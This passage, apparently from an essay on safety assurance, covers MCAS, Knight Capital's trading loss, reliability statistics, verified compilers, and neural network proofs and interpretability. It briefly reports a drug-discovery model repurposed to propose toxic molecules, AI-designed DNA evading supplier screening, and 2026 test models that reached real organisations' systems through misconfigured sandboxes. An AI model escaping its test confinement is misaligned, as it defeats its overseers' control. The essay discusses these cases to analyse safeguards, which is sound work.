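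Using both sensors mainly lowers the chance of a failure, because one bad sensor can no longer trigger MCAS. The limits on repetition and movement reduce the harm a failure can do, and would still protect the aircraft if both sensors gave the same false reading or the software had an unknown fault. The movement limit is probably the most important change, because it preserves the crew's ability to recover.

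MCAS could move only one part of the aircraft, but an FAA risk report indicated that leaving it unchanged could lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, Good Morning America reported. That is about one every three years.

### Knight Capital: small orders at high speed

Sending one share order is much less dangerous than moving a stabiliser. Knight Capital, a US broker, used a router called SMARS to carry out customers' orders. SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system, split it into smaller "child" orders if necessary, and sent them to exchanges. It had no investment strategy, but it could send any number of orders at computer speed, all backed by Knight's money.

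*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code had counted the shares already bought or sold so that the router would stop when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. The old code could now send smaller child orders indefinitely, but the fault had no effect for seven years.

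In July 2012 Knight set out to install new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated the old code. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran the old code.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

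Those figures work out to nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order and about 1,500 trades a second. The average trade involved about 100 shares and eventually cost Knight about $115. An engineer who considered the worst consequence of a single child order would have found nothing alarming, because the loss came from the combined effect of many orders.

The harm also reached other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy. Knight settled with the regulator without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them, but the size of the loss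 is not in dispute.

### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight did have checks against mistaken orders, but most ran before orders reached SMARS, its router, so they examined 212 legitimate orders and could not catch an error that SMARS introduced later. A price limit applied to SMARS's output, but not to orders like these, which had arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction.

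The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Staff had to watch the account on a monitoring screen, which did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, the positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

By a rough calculation, enforcing the $2 million limit might have cut Knight's loss from $460 million to about $140,000. This assumes that the positions grew evenly, so that they passed the limit in less than a second, and that the ratio of loss to position stayed the same. The real loss would have been somewhat higher, because orders already on their way to the exchanges could still have gone through. A sudden halt would also have interrupted other customers' trading, but both effects would have been small compared with the loss Knight suffered.

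A more precise limit would have compared the router's output with its input. If customers have ordered 1,000 shares, the router should not buy 2,000. The SEC gave this kind of check as an example of what Knight lacked. Engineers can write such a check without knowing about old code or reused flags. It would also have let normal orders through, while a simple limit on the account might have blocked them.

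Knight's staff could not do the job of an automatic stop. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the disabled old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the old code run on those servers too. Even if staff had needed only one minute to make the right decision, SMARS would have made about 90,000 trades in that time, at 1,500 a second.

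Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system's controls to prevent a repeat, but the SEC criticised the response as narrow because Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Knight had made one known failure less likely without limiting the damage from unknown ones. It could have done more with tools it already had, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

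Software that runs on many machines can build up harm in a similar way, even if it doesn't act quickly on any one of them. In 2024, for example, a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security product crashed millions of computers.

### A drug-discovery model and 40,000 toxic candidates

A drug-discovery model has a more restricted interface than MCAS or SMARS because it only produces descriptions of molecules. It cannot make or release a molecule, so its outputs do harm only if someone uses them.

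Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, was invited to speak about the misuse of AI at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues then had the company's software propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The team published the result in 2022 but decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances.

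This was misuse. The software did what its users asked, so making it less likely to fail would not have made the result any safer. Complete mechanistic understanding of it would have helped only if its owners had used that understanding to remove the model's ability to produce that result.

The main reply is that designing a molecule is very different from making a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation might be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that making a weapon is difficult but said a fast supply of candidate molecules could still speed up the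 work.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point limits what can be concluded from the figure of 40,000, which counts predictions. Nobody has checked how many are correct. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow design tool can produce dangerous suggestions quickly, but little evidence of how much closer those suggestions would bring anyone to a weapon. For now, the possible harm is limited mostly by the skill, materials and equipment that a weapon would require. The tool's developer does not control these limits and might not notice if they weakened.

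Urbina and his colleagues suggested that a developer could check users' credentials before giving them access. It could also keep the model on its own servers, behind an interface that avoids toxic results and limits how many molecules users can generate at once. A filter on toxicity seems more useful than a limit on numbers, because a single dangerous molecule may be enough to do harm. But the filter would have to recognise dangerous molecules that nobody has seen before. Restricting answers to a short list that people have already checked, which can make an oracle safer, does not suit this task, because the model's purpose is to suggest new molecules.

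### Biological tools that nobody can recall

The same problem arises across a much larger group of tools. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), describes AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable". These are models trained on biological data for jobs such as protein engineering or vaccine design. CLTR, a British think tank, collaborated with the research organisation RAND Europe on a risk index for such tools in 2025.

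*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities, and assessed 57 of those in detail. It rated each tool on the capabilities that someone could misuse, and on how mature and available it was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern, and 15 received "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

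The researchers deliberately picked advanced tools with a variety of capabilities relevant to misuse, so the proportion of dangerous tools among all 1,131 biological tools is probably much lower than the 23 per cent that received a Red rating. A Red rating is a judgement about potential. It does not mean that anyone has misused the tool or estimate how many people could be harmed. The index is meant to help governments and developers decide which tools to examine more closely.

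Its most important finding for severity caps is that more than 60 per cent of the Red tools are open source, so anyone can obtain and run them. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall or effectively restrict a tool after such a release. The filters and usage limits that Urbina's team proposed work only while users depend on the developer's servers. Users with their own copy can change the software and run it as often as they like.

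Zakaria also mentions two developments relevant to the difference between designing something and making it. In one, researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then produced working viruses from them. These viruses do not infect people, and the work took a capable laboratory, but it shows that some AI designs work when made. In the other, Microsoft researchers found that some AI-generated sequences could get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and the finding led to better screening. Both suggest that a developer should not assume later steps will always be hard enough to limit harm.

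A tool's narrowness can also disappear when people connect it to another system. Zakaria warns that the risk changes when a general-purpose AI system plans the work and uses biological tools to carry out parts of it, because a person might then need less expertise, even though the tools' own tasks and outputs stay the same. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues more broadly that ability in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster, even if the system is mediocre at everything else. This is an argument about what could happen, and the biological index supports it only as a possibility. MCAS is stronger evidence that narrow systems can kill, though through malfunction rather than misuse.

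### Limits that exist only on paper

Open release removes a developer's limits. A limit can also remain in the design but have no effect, like Knight's $2 million ceiling. In 2026, more than one AI laboratory disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations' systems because the isolation around the tests was misconfigured. These were general models, but their developers had meant to confine them to a test environment, and a worst-case estimate that assumed the confinement worked would have been wrong.

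The four conditions for a cap therefore have to hold for the system as people actually run it. Boeing could accurately describe MCAS as a function that moved the stabiliser, and Knight could describe SMARS as a program that passed on customers' orders. A drug-discovery model only suggests molecules. These narrow descriptions cover what each system was for, but its possible consequences were broader because they also depended on how often it could act, what it was connected to and who could use its output.

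## How understanding a system lowers the estimated chance of failure

At Boeing and at Knight, the limits on narrow systems were missing or did not work. When engineers cannot rely on such limits, or when even the limited harm would be too great, they have to make failures rare and have evidence that they are rare. Testing supplies some of that evidence, but for very rare failures most of it has to come from knowing how the system works.

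### Why testing runs out

Regulators require catastrophic failures of airliners to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in all the flights that aircraft of a given type will ever make. Bloomfield and Rushby put that total at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the requirement allows at most about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight.

Suppose engineers tried to demonstrate this by running the system and waiting for failures. If they treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

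n / (n + t)

When t equals n, the chance is one half, as mentioned earlier. After 10,000 failure-free hours, a little over a year, the chance of a billion more is about one in 100,000. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies side by side would still take more than a century.

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, still calls it impractical to demonstrate such low rates by mileage alone.

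Even a target of one failure in 1,000 uses, which looks easy by comparison, requires tests that meet demanding conditions. Testers must draw cases at random from the mix of situations the system will face in service, and they need a reliable way to tell right responses from wrong ones. Future conditions must also resemble those in the tests.

The usual calculations also assume that the result of one test does not affect the chances of the next. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which small departures from this assumption had a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case. With certain prior beliefs, a cautious assessor who allows for correlation between tests eventually becomes less confident as failure-free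 runs accumulate, because a system that is not quite good enough could also produce those runs.

A well-run test can miss a fault that a reader of the code would notice. A payroll program that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years without failing. A programmer who read the date-handling code might find the mistake in minutes.

### Adding what engineers know about the design

Engineers who understand a design can search it for faults directly. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into three checks: that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything else in the system, such as Knight's disused order code, is harmless.

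These checks produce a degree of confidence rather than a failure rate. They might, for example, justify 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no fault that could make it fail dangerously, which leaves a 5 per cent probability of imperfection. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, given this 95 per cent confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that confidence, the formula above would give only a one in eleven chance of 10n more hours without a failure.

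The method behind this result is conservative Bayesian inference. "Bayesian" means that assessors begin with a probability and update it as evidence comes in, and "conservative" means that they fill any gap in their knowledge with the assumption that gives the worst prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, set out the reasoning, which has five steps:

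1. The assessors state the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never fail dangerously, however long people use it.
2. With probability 1 − P, the system does have a fault, and it fails with some unknown probability q each time it is used.
3. Testers run the system n times without a failure. A fault-free system was certain to pass, while a faulty one had only a (1 − q)^n chance of passing, so the result raises confidence that the system has no fault.
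4. The chance that the system will also get through the next m uses is then

   [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

5. Since nobody knows q, the assessors use the value that makes this chance as small as possible.

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other set of beliefs about the faulty case, however complicated, gives a lower answer for the same P.

The worst value of q is in the middle, because a fault with a tiny q will hardly ever cause a failure, and tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a large q. So an assumption that sounds pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. An assessor who assumes that any faulty system fails nearly every time will be almost sure, after one success, that the system has no faults.

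To see where the tenfold figure comes from, suppose engineers test for 10,000 hours and want to predict the next 100,000. Suppose also that they have 1,000 systems and are 95 per cent confident that each has no fault, so that 950 have no fault and 50 have one. With these numbers, the worst fault is one that causes a failure about once every 41,000 hours. If all 50 faulty systems have it, about 11 fail during the tests and the engineers reject them. The other 39 pass, along with the 950 sound ones. About 36 of those 39 then fail in the next 100,000 hours. That is just under 4 per cent of the 989 systems that passed, so a system that passes has at least a 96 per cent chance of running for those hours without failing.

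The table shows how the prediction after n failure-free hours depends on prior confidence. Its first row uses the simple formula for testing alone, and the other rows give the worst case from conservative Bayesian inference.

| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Chance of n more hours without a failure | Chance of 10n more hours without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: every failure rate equally plausible | 50% | 9% |
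| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

However far ahead the engineers look, the worst case never falls below their prior confidence, because a system with no fault never fails.

Engineers can also collect the evidence in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few aircraft are in service. With 95 per cent prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to support a prediction for that year, and the year's flying would then support a prediction for the larger fleet in the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there are good prior grounds for confidence. The first passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when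 Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies the same approach to self-driving vehicles, using staged deployment to limit the risk while evidence builds up.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

The prediction depends on the prior confidence, which is hard to measure. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Experts on critical software see relatively few systems and seldom learn how reliable the good ones were. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, propose supporting this confidence with the record of earlier, similar systems. But nobody can be certain that an old system had no faults, only that reviewers examined it closely and that it ran for years without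 trouble.

The assessors also have to consider how bad a fault would be if the system had one. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software that, with 90 per cent confidence, has no catastrophic fault. This software meets a literal reading of the aviation requirement, since nobody would expect a catastrophe. But few people would accept the remaining 10 per cent chance of a fault if that fault could bring down one flight in 100. Testers have to rule out faults that bad, which takes far less than a billion hours of testing.

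Confidence that a tool has no faults has a practical advantage over a measured failure rate when the tool goes to a new customer. The failure rate can change, because it depends on how often each situation comes up. Software that handles every situation correctly will do so however often each one occurs, provided that no new kinds of situation arise.

### Random programs against a proved compiler

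If understanding a system lowers the chance of faults, systems that people have verified in detail should have fewer of them. Compilers allow a good comparison because several do the same job. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run, so a compiler bug can introduce a fault into a program whose code is correct.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool the team built to write random C programs. They designed it to write only programs with a single correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. They took an output that differed from the rest as a sign of a bug in the compiler used for that version.

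They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies used for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority. The compilers' standard test suites had missed these bugs.

One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the source code, and the researchers found six bugs there. Two more arose because CompCert's mathematical description of one type of processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster, but the researchers found none in CompCert's. They spent about six years of processor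 time testing its latest development version and could not make it produce wrong code. Its main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler.

Csmith's failure to find bugs in CompCert's middle stages does not prove that there are none. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that a random-testing tool can stop finding bugs because it never writes the kinds of program that would expose them. After Csmith had apparently found all the bugs it could in the compilers GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. Still, Csmith had found plenty of bugs in the middle stages of the other compilers, so finding none in CompCert's is good evidence that the proof made a difference. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. The missing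 size limit was a small error in one of these descriptions.

### Sixteen bugs at the edges of proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same kind of gap in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof about how the copies stay consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

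Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, treated each read from the network as a whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice if the network duplicated a message.

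Fonseca and colleagues looked for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the team found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. They also made testing more efficient, because most of the remaining faults were in a few hundred lines of code around those parts. The team built a testing tool for this code that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

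Three prototypes are a small sample, and a proof takes a lot of work. In a post to a system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same effort on other techniques. Neither the compiler study nor Fonseca's made that comparison. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement over whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

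Some developers verify only a design and then write the code by hand. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes bugs in programs that implement it. In such cases, the proof about the design still holds, but the code differs slightly from the design.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

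A proof may imply that a failure is impossible, and a careful analysis may put its chance at one in a billion. Either conclusion is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula, in which X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

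The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it is not, and reviewers see a 1 per cent chance that it is not. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the analysis. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Lowering the analysts' own figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it. If a proof makes P(X | A) zero, the entire risk is in the second term, which includes failures such as the bugs around CompCert and the three distributed systems.

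A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is plausible even for expert work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong drug dose about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right.

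A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States needed about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, far more than the risk of two in a billion per year that the analysis allowed. The analysis did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, when anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake after the collider had been running for five years. Their revised estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still reach a true and reassuring conclusion.

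The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the physics but applied it too narrowly. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Such a number may follow from a theory, but it cannot be the actual chance of disaster unless the theory and every step of the calculation are almost unimaginably certain.

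If an analysis that puts the risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk can be only slightly lower than that figure but could be much higher. Safety arguments are still useful under the formula, because a second, independent argument may be sound even if the first is flawed. If each of two arguments has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about one in ten million. This only works if the arguments don't share an assumption, and arguments about the same system often do.

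Testing can reduce the other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without failing. So a few thousand trials without a failure are good evidence that the chance of failure is at most about one in 1,000 per use, even if the safety argument is worthless.

### When every component works as designed

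One of the bugs in Chapar came from combining two parts that each worked as designed. Chapar's algorithm was correct on the assumption that the network delivered messages reliably, but the servers sent their messages by UDP, a simple and fast method that may lose or repeat a message. As a result, a repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

On the 737 MAX, MCAS also followed its specification when it responded to a false sensor reading. A proof that the code matched that specification would have confirmed that MCAS would keep pushing the nose down in response to such a reading.

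*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident involving a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Aircraft makers achieved this record mostly with code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, and made little use of formal proof. Accident investigators trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. For aircraft, at least, better proofs of individual components would not address the main cause of accidents.

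Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers try to understand a whole system in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the people and other systems involved.
2. State what the system should do in that environment.
3. Look for circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
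6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Set out the whole case so that other people can challenge it.

The proofs for seL4 and CompCert belong to step 7. Boeing made its mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react in step 1, and they undermined the steps that followed. Engineers often have to repeat the sequence because a safeguard can create a new hazard. If they add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they have to ask what happens when that system fails.

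Some AI researchers hope to obtain guarantees from a mathematical model of the world, a formal safety specification and a program that checks the AI system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this "guaranteed safe AI" approach explicitly covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. They consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the hardest and the most likely to go wrong, and these steps depend heavily on human skill and experience.

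A narrow task makes the first five steps easier because the tool's makers can study the setting in which it will work. The developers of a general-purpose AI model don't know all the places where people will use it, so they cannot list the hazards, and that job falls to whoever builds a product with the model. The makers of a narrow tool still have trouble with steps 6 and 7 if the tool is an opaque neural network.

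## How well learned models are understood, and whether narrow ones are easier

Studying a neural network's internal workings can lower the estimated chance of failure only if it lets researchers correctly predict what the network will do with untested inputs. For example, they might predict that a network never gives the all-clear when another aircraft is directly ahead, and give a reason to believe this for every distance and speed in a stated range. Researchers can already prove such statements about some small networks.

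### Proofs for a network with five inputs

ACAS Xu advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, possibly too large for the limited computers that regulators certify for aircraft. As a possible replacement, developers trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

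Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and angles vary continuously, so any number of simulations leaves gaps between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) closed these gaps for several properties by proving that they hold for whole regions of inputs.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units of a common type called ReLU. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive ("on"), or zero if it is not ("off"). Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can check. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

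Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It searches for an input that would break the property, and it works out which units can only be in one state within the region. A toy network shows the idea. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by checking two cases. The first unit's total, x, is never negative here, so that unit always passes on x. Only the second unit can be either on or off. If x is at most 0.5, then y = x + 1 − 2x = 1 − x. If x is more than 0.5, then y = x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the two checks cover infinitely many inputs.

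On the real networks, Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 they checked would give the all-clear in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. A property about distant, slow aircraft held for 41 networks, but the search timed out on the other four. Checking that property took about 110 hours in total. For another property, the search found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

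One of the requirements was itself flawed. The researchers had expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow, but 35 of the 36 networks they checked broke this rule. They later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

Katz and colleagues also point out that their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so it did not strictly guarantee its own answers.

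These proofs didn't require anyone to understand how the networks reach their advice, so a network can be opaque and still have proven properties. But the proofs cover only the properties someone thought to state, and an engineer who understood how the network works might notice a danger that nobody had listed.

### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Such proofs have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, in less than two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of these questions originally took days to answer, and attempts at others never finished.

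The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for it. VGGNet16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but its properties are much weaker, because each covers only small changes to some or all of the pixels in a single photograph. The ACAS Xu properties cover broad ranges of distances, angles and speeds. This is possible because engineers can describe "an aircraft close by and straight ahead" with five numbers, whereas nobody can describe the set of all pictures of a stop sign that way.

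A network's design affects how hard it is to verify, as does its size. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are hard to verify because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways. The competition's image transformers had only about 70,000 parameters, and the winner proved 123 of 200 properties about them. Another program, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so it would catch few false claims of proof, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten results elsewhere in the competition.

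Proof programs can have bugs like any other software. The organisers penalised one of the better-placed programs for 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner for one. The runner-up had none, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of it over two months. The organisers hope eventually to require programs to output a proof with each positive answer. That would let users check a result without trusting the program that found it.

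Better proof methods also can't prove a property that a network doesn't have. No program proved any of the 45 properties of a set of traffic-sign classifiers, and the winning program found counterexamples to 36. For small networks that screen sentences sent to chatbots, the best programs proved 418 properties and refuted 662. Some of those refutations may be harmless, because the programs search a region of numbers that represents variations on a sentence, and parts of that region may not match any sentence a person could write.

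For language models, the provable regions are smaller still. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent a short prompt. At the main size of change, the method succeeded for 20 of 50 prompts. The researchers got this result after doubling their calculated error margin, because a smaller increase had allowed some false certificates, so the certificates depend partly on a margin chosen by testing.

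### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works with much less calculation than someone who has to try every input. By this reasoning, a shorter proof indicates a better explanation.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can test each model on all of them and find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent.

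The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention, which determines how much that item affects the output. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and they copy the number with the most attention to the output. If the input is 12, 50, 7 and 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50.

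The table shows what happened when they used this explanation to shorten the proof.

| Method | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its main parts and check each part fully | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed explanation of each part | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker, even though the networks are just as accurate as before. The gap arises because the explanation covers the networks' regular pattern of attention and copying but leaves out small irregular values that look like noise. A proof has to allow for these values combining in the worst possible way unless someone can show that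 they don't.

This gets worse as networks get deeper. Let e be the largest possible error after one layer of a network. If the next layer can multiply an error by up to K and adds up to d of its own, the new limit is

K × e + d

With invented values of K = 2 and d = 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.01 after the first layer but about 41 after twelve. The real error might stay near 0.01 throughout because the individual errors mostly cancel out. Without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof can't use that fact. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of unexplained error a key challenge for the approach.

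The same method can expose a bad explanation. Several researchers had published accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid shape. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns those accounts and a new one into proofs. The new account gives shorter proofs and stronger guarantees, and the paper argues that the earlier ones did not fully explain the networks' behaviour. Researchers had studied these networks closely, but nobody would have noticed the gap from the accounts alone.

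So far, people have had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a possible way to automate the work. A crosscoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values, across several layers, as a short list of active features, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder in principle and tests the idea on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method gives a meaningful limit on the error within a single layer of one kind, but across the whole model the errors are so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

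*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the proof program α,β-CROWN to find a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, and to prove that the circuit keeps working across a range of inputs. The method is limited to models that α,β-CROWN can handle, which don't yet include the most advanced ones.

Smaller networks are clearly easier to explain, but full explanations are hard to find even for networks much smaller than these. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, offered as test cases for understanding models completely. ARC does not think researchers are close to fully explaining the whole collection.

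### What researchers can explain in large language models

Most researchers who study large language models look for partial explanations. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a simpler version that they had trained, made of features that people could label. For each prompt, they then graphed how these features influenced one another to produce the answer.

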